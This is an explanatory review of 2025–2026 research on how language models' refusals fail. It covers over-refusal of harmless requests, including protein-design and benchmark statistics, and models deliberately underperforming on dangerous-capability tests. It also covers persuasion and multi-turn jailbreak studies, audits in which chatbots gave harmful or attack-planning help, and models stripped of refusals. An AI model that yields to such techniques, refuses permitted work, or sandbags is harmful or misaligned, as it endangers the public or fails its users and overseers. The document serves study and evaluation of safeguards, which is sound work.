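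The main study tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, 2026) asked the models how to make six regulated drugs or ingredients. For each persuasion technique, they wrote a persuasive request and a comparison request of similar length and tone. They ran each combination of model, substance, technique and version 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total. The models complied with 35.3% of the comparison requests and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

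All three models complied more often under every technique, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average gain ranged from 7 to 36 percentage points across techniques. For one substance, however, an appeal to shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. The models sometimes recognized the persuasion attempt, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it.

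The difference between the two versions is more informative than the rates. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes didn't, so 35.3% isn't a typical failure rate. The figures also include partial answers that left out essential details. Wording mattered even without persuasion. Compliance with the comparison requests ranged from 19% to 57% across the seven techniques, a spread more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

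The effect was smaller in the second study, 16 points instead of about 39. This suggests that newer models are harder to persuade, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the preliminary study used a weaker model and included a much milder request.

#### Newer models react in different ways

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested another technique on nine models in August 2026. In studies of people, someone who has just refused a large request is more likely to agree to a smaller one. Jordan used 60 mostly harmless requests for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind is the worst at admitting mistakes, and ran each ten times per condition.

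Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these requests when asked directly and 65.8% after it had refused a larger version. Asking for the larger version first also raised compliance in three other Claude models, but lowered it by 15.5 to 23 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not significantly raise any model's compliance with requests from public refusal tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

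A persuasion technique that works on one model can therefore fail on another, even from the same company. Jordan's results don't show that this technique unlocks dangerous content, because the gains were confined to opinions. Meincke and colleagues' findings are more worrying in that respect, but they tested smaller, cheaper models, and the results may not carry over to leading ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to test with their six substances, because Jordan found that it consistently refused only one of them in the first place.

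### Requests to persuade other people

Refusal training can also miss an entire kind of request. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published in August 2025 by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, introduced a test of whether models will argue for harmful acts. The model under test is asked to change a user's mind, a second model plays the user, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. Leading models refused almost all direct requests for help with a crime, but many tried to persuade someone else to commit one. On plainly harmful subjects, even the most cautious model in the original test attempted persuasion about a quarter of the time.

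Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 (*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts to persuade on subjects such as mass murder, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of these requests without a jailbreak, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

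The original instructions described the task as research and added an emotional appeal. Without either, Gemini 3 Pro still complied with 75% of the requests, so the stated purpose accounted for only a small part of the failure. The amount of reasoning mattered more, as the model attempted the task about 90% of the time at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had attempt rates near zero at every setting.

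Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier versions. Google saw no evidence that it manipulated more effectively, but Kowal and colleagues point out that the sample was too small to rule this out. FAR.AI's test measures attempts to persuade, not whether anyone would change their mind. The published examples place the instructions in the system prompt, so the results show what an operator could get the model to do and may not match what users of the Gemini app would see. Rates also rose and fell sharply between earlier Gemini versions, so these results may not apply to later ones.

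The GPT and Claude results show that a developer can close such a gap within months. Doing so probably hinders few legitimate users, since almost nobody has a good reason to ask for a sincere argument in favor of child abuse.

### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long interactions because parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

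Long conversations probably weaken refusals for several reasons. A model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, so once it has given some help, more help fits the pattern. Most safety training uses short exchanges, so the model is trained less on long ones. A persistent user also gets many attempts.

#### Measuring the decline turn by turn

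*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) studied three open-weight models in much longer conversations than most tests use. The conversations started from two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged every response.

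Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first responses were safe. The share fell to 38–61% by the sixth response and 15–44% by the 51st. Most of the decline came early, but it continued long after many tests stop.

Later in the conversations, the simulated user's messages generally became milder, while the model's responses kept getting worse. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, its responses should have improved. Salmani and Lewis conclude that the accumulated history probably matters, though they caution that a user can still pursue the original aim through a mild message. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe response, so in some of the later failures the model may only have been adding to help it had already given. The study tested only two requests on three fairly small models, so it shows that the decline can happen but not how common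 it is.

Refusals can weaken as early as the second response. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which users with no malicious intent said they planned to treat themselves. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4% later included unsafe guidance. Among conversations with a safe first response, the share that became unsafe at the second ranged from 21.5% to 79.9%, depending on the kind of follow-up question.

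#### Cisco's tests of closed models

Closed models show a similar weakness, but not all of them. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models on single requests and in conversations where the attacker could adapt. Their employer, Cisco, sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. They sent each model 2,006 single requests and made 6,986 attacks in conversations across all 15 models. Eight of the results were:

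| Model | Attack success rate, single requests | Attack success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single requests, but attacks in conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude.

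All three Amazon models in the study did better in conversations than on single requests, so a conversation isn't always the harder test. Some of the single requests were disguised, and these models may have been especially bad at recognising the disguises. The two sets of tests also used different attacks, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

Conley and Chang tested the models without product filters or system prompts and deliberately chose difficult requests. Some attacks were meant only to elicit profanity or misuse of brand names, so the 24.7% success rate against GPT-5.4 doesn't mean that it gave dangerous help a quarter of the time. Cisco has an interest in recommending more testing, which is a reason for caution about its advice, but OpenAI had acknowledged the same weakness in its own product nine months earlier.

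Turning on reasoning cut the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations by about 45 percentage points. Because the researchers changed nothing else, this is the best evidence in these studies that changing a setting can by itself strengthen refusals. Gemini 3 Pro also improved with more reasoning in FAR.AI's test. The same setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which refused almost every extreme request anyway.

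#### Using the conversation to improve refusals

Earlier messages can also help a model refuse correctly. A question about medication doses looks ordinary until the model connects it with a remark about suicide 20 messages earlier. OpenAI has trained its models to make such connections. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

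In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. It said safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these percentages how many failures remain.

OpenAI also began keeping short "safety summaries", notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Without them, the model would have no record of the risk when a user started a new chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They cover self-harm and harm to others, but not yet biology or cybersecurity.

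Many of the tests behind these gains involved people in distress, who usually aren't trying to defeat the safeguards. A determined attacker can leave out the warning signs.

### The cost of refusing more

One response is to make models stricter, so that they ignore claims that a request is for research and refuse whenever it might be dangerous. Critics object that this would fail the much larger number of people who ask for good reasons. The strength of that objection depends on how often models already refuse harmless requests.

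In August 2026, Jordan tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public test sets. The table shows how often each model refused requests from three harmless sets and one harmful set.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
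| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

*Refusals written by the model; requests blocked by a filter are not included.*

The models have nearly stopped refusing the requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. They still refuse many requests in newer sets, which contain harmless questions chosen because models struggle to recognise them as harmless. Ordinary users ask such questions much less often, so these figures don't measure how often models refuse everyday requests.

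Filters blocked another 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 in OR-Bench-Hard and 13.0% of those in FalseReject. Across all ten sets, filters blocked 794 requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused 790, so making the model more lenient would solve only part of the problem.

The models that refused more harmful requests weren't always better at telling them apart from harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 refused more harmful requests than any other model, but also by far the most harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many harmful requests as GPT-5 mini, but less than half as many of the harmless ones in FalseReject. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmful requests, but they didn't necessarily give dangerous help, because a safe partial answer doesn't count as a refusal and filters blocked another 16.3% of the requests to Opus 5.

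#### When professionals ask

Strict refusals hinder legitimate work most in fields where that work looks dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models about protein design. They wrote the requests in groups of three, with each group describing nearly the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a risky microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

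To measure how well each model told the groups apart, the researchers used Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses everything has a J of zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It had become stricter (a lower c in signal detection terms) but was no better at detecting high-risk requests.

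Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write from the perspective of researchers who use AI for automated laboratory work, where one refusal can halt a series of steps. Their high-risk requests also concern proteins that scientists study legitimately, so refusing all of them wouldn't be ideal either. But results varied widely on identical requests, which suggests that many refusals reflect a provider's general caution more than the danger of the particular request.

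#### Where stricter refusals make sense

The objection is weakest for requests that have few legitimate uses or could lead to mass casualties. On those subjects, a developer can tell its model to disregard unverified claims of research and give real specialists access through a vetting programme. The objection is much stronger for medicine, security and ordinary chemistry, where most people who ask have good reasons and few would go through vetting for one question.

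Asking for an explanation instead of something usable can further reduce refusals of harmless or controversial requests. Jordan took 265 such requests that models had sometimes refused, all of which asked for something usable, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same subject. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. A model that offers an explanation when it declines to give instructions, as safe-completion training encourages, would give many of these users at least part of what they need.

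A firm first refusal may also protect less than it appears to. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), models that started with safer responses ended with about the same harmfulness scores as the others. Flat refusals hindered users with harmless aims more. Even when these users explained what they wanted, the usefulness of the conversation recovered to only 48.4%.

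## Tests of the assistants people use

Researchers usually test a model in the laboratory through its API, without some of the protections that a consumer app adds. In 2026, three groups published tests of the consumer assistants: researchers at McGill University in Canada, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that worked with CNN. All three obtained harmful help from most of the products they tested. Their results sometimes differed, though, and Meta AI was among the safest assistants in McGill's test but among the least safe in CCDH's.

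### The McGill audit

In May and June 2026, Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the harms named in Bill C-34, a Canadian online safety bill. They left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons and wrote ten goals covering the other six harms: intimate images made without consent, bullying of children, self-harm by children, hatred, violence and terrorism. They pursued each goal three times in English and three times in French.

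An AI model played the attacker in every conversation and had up to 20 messages to reach its goal. A larger AI model scored each reply, and neither model came from a company whose product was under test. The researchers tested the apps with software that operated a web browser from a logged-in account, as an ordinary user would. They also ran the same attacks through the API, except for Meta AI, which had no public API at the time. The assistant supplied the harmful content in 145 (35%) of the 420 valid conversations.

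| Product | Successful attacks, API | Successful attacks, app | Model behind the API | Model behind the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 37 of 60 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash Lite |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 60 (62%) | 23 of 60 (38%) | GPT-5.3-chat | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 |
| Claude | 1 of 60 (2%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
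| Meta AI | Not tested | 3 of 60 (5%) | None | A Llama model |

#### What the apps added

If an app's extra protections work, attacks should succeed less often in the app than through the API. Only ChatGPT showed a clear drop, from 62% through the API to 38% in the app. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the app used a different model from the API. The researchers' free account received GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and GPT-5.5 the other 7%, and ChatGPT sometimes switched between them during a conversation.

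The drop could come from ChatGPT's system prompt, from filters that left no visible trace, or from the change of model. An attack counted as a success only if the content was convincing and specific, so a smaller model may appear safer because it writes worse answers. Running the same attacks on GPT-5.3-mini through the API would have shown how much of the drop came from the model.

Gemini's app did no better overall than its API, so whatever Google added to the app had no measurable benefit. The researchers didn't see the app block anything. The comparison isn't exact, because the app alternated between two models.

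Claude is the only product for which the researchers tested the same model, Haiku 4.5, through both the app and the API. It failed only once through the API, which left almost nothing for the app to prevent. It failed four times in the app, each time on intimate images, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers recorded no filter blocks in Claude's app, so most of the app's resistance probably came from safety training.

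Meta AI relied on a filter that blocked 87% of conversations. Most of these blocks came at the first message, which was harmless, and some locked the account for 24 hours. A product that blocks harmless messages will rarely supply harmful content, but it also blocks users who have no harmful intent. The audit didn't measure over-refusal, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users Meta's filter blocked.

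Steel and colleagues defend that choice on commercial grounds, arguing that a company loses customers to competitors when its product refuses too much, but rarely loses one because its chatbot harmed someone. Anthropic quickly narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, which fits this argument. Even so, a regulator that scored products only on harmful answers would reward the filter that blocks the most, even if it also blocks harmless requests.

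The audit also can't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because an app differs from an API in its prompt, filters, account data and sometimes its model, and the researchers could observe only the combined result. They accessed the APIs through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, so the API results may differ slightly from those a developer would get directly.

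In a policy memo on the audit, Steel and colleagues describe a fortyfold gap between products. That figure matches a comparison of attack success rates on Gemini's app (67%) and Claude's API (2%). Between apps, the widest gap is about thirteenfold, from 40 successful attacks on Gemini to three on Meta AI. In both comparisons, attacks that usually worked on one assistant almost never worked on the other, so a low failure rate was technically possible in mid-2026.

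#### Differences between harms

The overall rates combine failures that differ greatly in seriousness. ChatGPT's app helped with intimate images in all six attempts and with bullying in four of six, mainly by pointing to image tools and writing generic abusive messages. Self-harm content was more dangerous because a user could act on it directly. On one self-harm goal, Gemini's app gave specific overdose information in two of six attempts, while Claude refused every time.

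The assistants offered a crisis line or similar support in 49 of 84 conversations about self-harm. In half of those 49, the offer came by the second reply. Claude's app offered support in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT's in six and Gemini's in five. In three of the 49, the assistant also supplied the harmful content, so a test that checked only for an offer of support would have passed them.

### The GAO's covert tests

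The McGill team measured how often one automated attacker succeeded within 20 messages, while GAO investigators checked whether a person with more time could get a usable attack plan at all. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. GAO randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill or injure many people, or an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy.

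All four platforms supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. That time covers the whole test, including the planning, so it isn't comparable with the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts took to find a jailbreak.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full GAO report, describes the design in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts under false identities, starting with free ones and later paying for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. They planned to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

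#### Safeguards that reacted too late

Prompts that the investigators had prepared from published research failed on all four platforms, according to Brinsa. The platforms' responses during the tests included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. GAO got past these safeguards with techniques that it describes as common but did not publish.

Some reactions came after the investigators had what they wanted. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error.

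Detecting a dangerous user also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT conversations of an 18-year-old who later killed eight people in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Steel and colleagues report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account without alerting the police, according to the CCDH summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company lowered its threshold for contacting the police.

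#### How strong the evidence is

GAO checked the information more thoroughly than most researchers check an AI model's answers. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials in shops, and visited suggested locations. They did not build anything and could not verify every step. GAO called information viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans" made with it, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed. One platform proposed a convention center on a date when the center had no event.

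GAO also acknowledges that the information wasn't new. In its view, the platforms helped by assembling it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The "weeks or months" figure is an estimate, because all four tests used an AI platform.

The investigators tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. Four successes in four tests establish that such failures were possible on every platform, but say little about how often they happen. If every platform had the same chance p of producing a plan, the chance of four successes would be

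p⁴.

With p = 0.5, that is about 6%, so even a chance of one in two is hard to rule out.

GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which was which. Even if it had, readers couldn't compare the companies fairly, because GAO tested two platforms on one scenario and two on another.

GAO's success with Claude is consistent with Claude's low failure rate in McGill's test. GAO's investigators could work for up to 24 hours and change their approach, so they had a better chance than McGill's single AI attacker with 20 messages. McGill also tested the small Haiku 4.5 model on a free account, while GAO's investigators bought a Claude subscription.

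#### The companies' responses

According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Brinsa quotes three of their letters in more detail.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, so by its count more than 99% were acceptable. GAO still obtained a viable plan, which would count as one failure in one test of ChatGPT. Both counts can be correct, because a few bad responses may be enough for a plan, and responses that are acceptable individually may be dangerous together. But OpenAI was also assessing its own product against its own rules.

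Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content, and wrote that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". That is sensible, but in GAO's tests all the protections together failed to prevent a plan.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO's results came from paid US accounts, for which it has separate moderation rules. Brinsa, citing the news site FedScoop, adds that the company considers such accounts a lower risk than free or foreign ones. A payment record makes a user easier to identify, but GAO's investigators bought their subscriptions under false identities.

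Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings on AI risks in January 2027, when she will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

### Simulated teenagers planning violence

According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, CCDH and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 by having researchers pose as 13-year-old boys and simply ask for help with violent attacks. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

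CCDH and CNN published *Killer Apps*, the results of tests on 10 chatbots, in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers used two accounts, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses, or roughly 70 for each chatbot. They first made the user's violent intentions clear, then asked about weapons and places to attack, according to *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces CCDH's findings.

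Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to the security association ASIS. Perplexity, an AI search service, helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, often giving the number of a crisis line. Character.AI was the only chatbot to explicitly encourage violence, in seven cases.

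Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* mentions maps and weapon advice as examples of the help the chatbots gave. Much of that help is harmless in other contexts. A map of a school is useful to a new parent, for example, and giving one is harmful only when the chatbot has reason to think the user plans an attack. CCDH was therefore mainly testing whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said earlier.

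The users' apparent intentions should have made the requests easier to refuse, as openly harmful purposes did in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. This makes CCDH's high compliance rates more worrying, because a real attacker could leave out the warning signs that the testers gave the chatbots.

All the scenarios in CCDH's test were violent, so it couldn't measure over-refusal. CCDH tested the products as they were in late 2025. OpenAI began to introduce age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026, before CCDH published the results. CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation of online services, which is a reason to look closely at what it counted as help.

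### Why Meta AI did badly in one test and well in the other

Meta AI helped in 97% of responses in CCDH's test. About six months later, in a test at McGill that differed in several ways, attacks on it succeeded in 5% of conversations.

| | CCDH and CNN | McGill |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Simulated user | A 13-year-old boy who appears to plan violence | A determined user whose first message is harmless |
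| Harms | Violent attacks | Six kinds, including violence and terrorism |
| What the testers counted | Single responses | Whole conversations |
| What counted as a failure | Practical help | Convincing and specific harmful content |
| Meta AI's failure rate | 97% | 5% |

The choice of harms can't explain the gap between the McGill team's results and CCDH's. Of the team's 60 conversations with Meta AI, 24 concerned violence or terrorism, the subjects closest to CCDH's. Meta AI failed in three of the 60, and two of those failures concerned intimate images, so it failed in at most one of the 24.

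Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use age inference to give suspected teenagers extra protection, so it should have treated an account registered to a 13-year-old more strictly than an adult's. Either those protections weren't active on CCDH's accounts or they didn't cover this kind of request.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. A map or general advice about weapons could count as help for CCDH, but would meet McGill's stricter standard only if it was specific enough to serve the attacker's goal. However, a stricter standard lowers every product's score, and attacks on Gemini's app still succeeded 67% of the time under McGill's.

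Meta's filter explains more of Meta AI's 5% failure rate. Each conversation in the McGill test ended at the first success or the first block, so the 87% that Meta AI blocked could not go on to fail. Of the roughly eight conversations that weren't blocked, three produced harmful content. If the blocked conversations had failed at the same rate without the filter, Meta AI's overall rate would have been about 38%, the same as for ChatGPT's app. Eight conversations are too few for a reliable estimate, and requests about intimate images were probably overrepresented among them because the filter caught those less often. But the results suggest that the model behind the filter was much less resistant than the 5% figure implies.

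The filter must also have been absent or behaved differently during CCDH's test, because a chatbot that blocks most conversations can't help in 97% of its responses. Meta may have added or tightened it between December and May. The filter may also have been reacting to the McGill accounts rather than the messages. The researchers could not create a new account for every conversation, so earlier attacks may have made an account look suspicious. That would explain why the filter blocked harmless openings and locked accounts for a day.

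The product has therefore probably changed, but this is unproven. Repeating CCDH's questions from new accounts would show whether Meta AI had become safer for a teenager who asks directly. The McGill result doesn't show this, because most of its conversations with Meta AI ended before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

### What an audit can establish about a changing product

Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the McGill audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated all their API tests on it with the same goals, attacker and grader.

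| Successful attacks | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All harms | 58% | 62% |
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism (English) | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Intimate images | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All English conversations | 57% | 77% |
| All French conversations | 60% | 47% |

The overall rate hardly changed, but Gemini became much better at resisting attacks about self-harm and much worse at resisting attacks about bullying. The counts are small, so the size of each change is uncertain. Even so, a regulator that had approved the older model's handling of bullying would have had little reason to rely on that approval after the update.

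Results also varied even when a product had not been updated. The McGill researchers ran up to three attempts for each combination of product, goal, language and access route. Some attempts succeeded and others failed in 27% of the 140 combinations, including 50% of those for Gemini and 5% of those for Claude. Part of this variation comes from the attacker, which wrote new messages each time.

Three refusals in a row are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three times in one test out of eight.

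A harmful answer is stronger evidence, because it proves that the product could give that answer on that date. GAO's four tests are enough to refute a claim that any of those platforms reliably prevented attack planning in spring 2026. Repeated tests can also show large differences between products, such as the one between Gemini's app and Claude's, but they can't rank products that are a few points apart, such as Claude's app at 7% and Meta AI's at 5%.

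An audit can't certify versions of a product released after its testing. GAO tested in the spring and published its results on November 18. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The companies' claims of improvement since the tests may be true, but GAO's results can't confirm or refute them.

More frequent testing would help, and automated tests are cheap. The McGill team spent about $42 on API access for its models and graders, plus the cost of running the attacker on its own hardware. A regulator could afford to repeat such a test after every release. It would have to change the attacks periodically, since a developer can train a model to resist a fixed set. It would also still need human testers to find out what persistent people can do.

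Repeating the tests would not solve every problem, because an assistant may remember earlier conversations on the same account, or recognise a test and behave more cautiously. Steel and colleagues searched their transcripts for references to earlier conversations and found none, but memory could affect an answer without showing in the transcript.

Outsiders also can't tell which safeguard produced a result unless the company helps them. Of the four companies in the McGill audit, only Anthropic discloses which content filters it runs on its consumer product. Meta and Google publish filters for other developers but don't say whether their own assistants use them. An auditor trying to explain a gap like ChatGPT's would need the company's record of which model answered each message and which filters checked it.

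## Why models without refusals produce dangerous content

A language model gains the ability to produce dangerous content before it learns to refuse. Its pretraining text covers hazardous subjects along with harmless ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models abilities almost indiscriminately, and that later training only brings out those abilities in a form people can use.

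If none of the examples in that later training is a refusal, the model learns to answer whatever it is asked. A question about a poison has the same form as a question about a cake, and the model has seen no examples that treat them differently. Safety training supplies those examples, so a model that never had safety training, or has lost its effects, will usually answer both.

### Four kinds of unrestricted model

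People call several kinds of model "unrestricted" or "uncensored", and these differ in why they lack refusals and in who can use them.

| Kind of model | Why it lacks refusals | Usual response to a harmful request | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | It has had no instruction or safety training | Continues the text, sometimes with an answer | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
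| Helpful-only model | The developer trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse | Answers nearly everything | The developer |
| Stripped model | Someone deliberately removed an open-weight model's refusals | Answers nearly everything | Anyone who downloads it |
| Model weakened by later training | Training for another purpose eroded its refusals | Refuses some requests and answers others | Whoever adapted it, and their customers |

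Making a helpful-only model takes deliberate work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. The company removed safety-related requests and refusals from the post-training data, then used a reward model to train the model to answer every request. A helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, still refused requests in some areas.

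The weakened model is the easiest to overlook because nobody set out to make it. A business might train an open-weight model further on its own documents and unintentionally remove some of its refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering. The original developer's safety results no longer apply to the altered weights, so the business needs to test refusals again before it releases the product.

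### How developers use helpful-only models

When a model refuses to plan a covert influence campaign, testers can't tell how well it could plan one. Developers therefore measure some dangerous abilities on a helpful-only version of the model. Its score approximates what a user could get if every refusal failed.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence operation by itself, using both the fully trained model and a "helpful-only" version without refusals. The helpful-only version fell well short, and the fully trained model refused to take part. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was more capable at this task than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained models, their refusals could have hidden this increase.

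Helpful-only models also help developers check the tests themselves, because a test will understate the danger if a model deliberately underperforms. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals, deliberate errors and unusually unhelpful answers.

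### Stripped models in circulation

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 of these "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports, gives a lower figure. NCITE (2026) wrote in September that more than 5,000 such models existed, up from none in 2023. By either count the number has grown quickly, though it probably includes many versions of the same popular models and doesn't measure use. Nobody can count the users, because the models run on people's own computers without an internet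 connection.

The two models with refusals removed in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but one would expect high compliance, since refusals are the only safeguard built into downloaded weights.

#### The demonstrations to Congress

On April 22, 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door session in which members of the House typed requests into models stripped of their refusals. The organisers concealed the names of the models, which came from the United States and abroad. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's report on the session. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE had also given an ordinary model and a stripped one the same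 request for an attack plan. The ordinary model refused, and the stripped one gave step-by-step instructions.

The committee invited NCITE back on September 1 for an all-day exhibition, where lawmakers and their staff could try the models at seven stations. Don Bacon, who represents Omaha, had not known such models existed.

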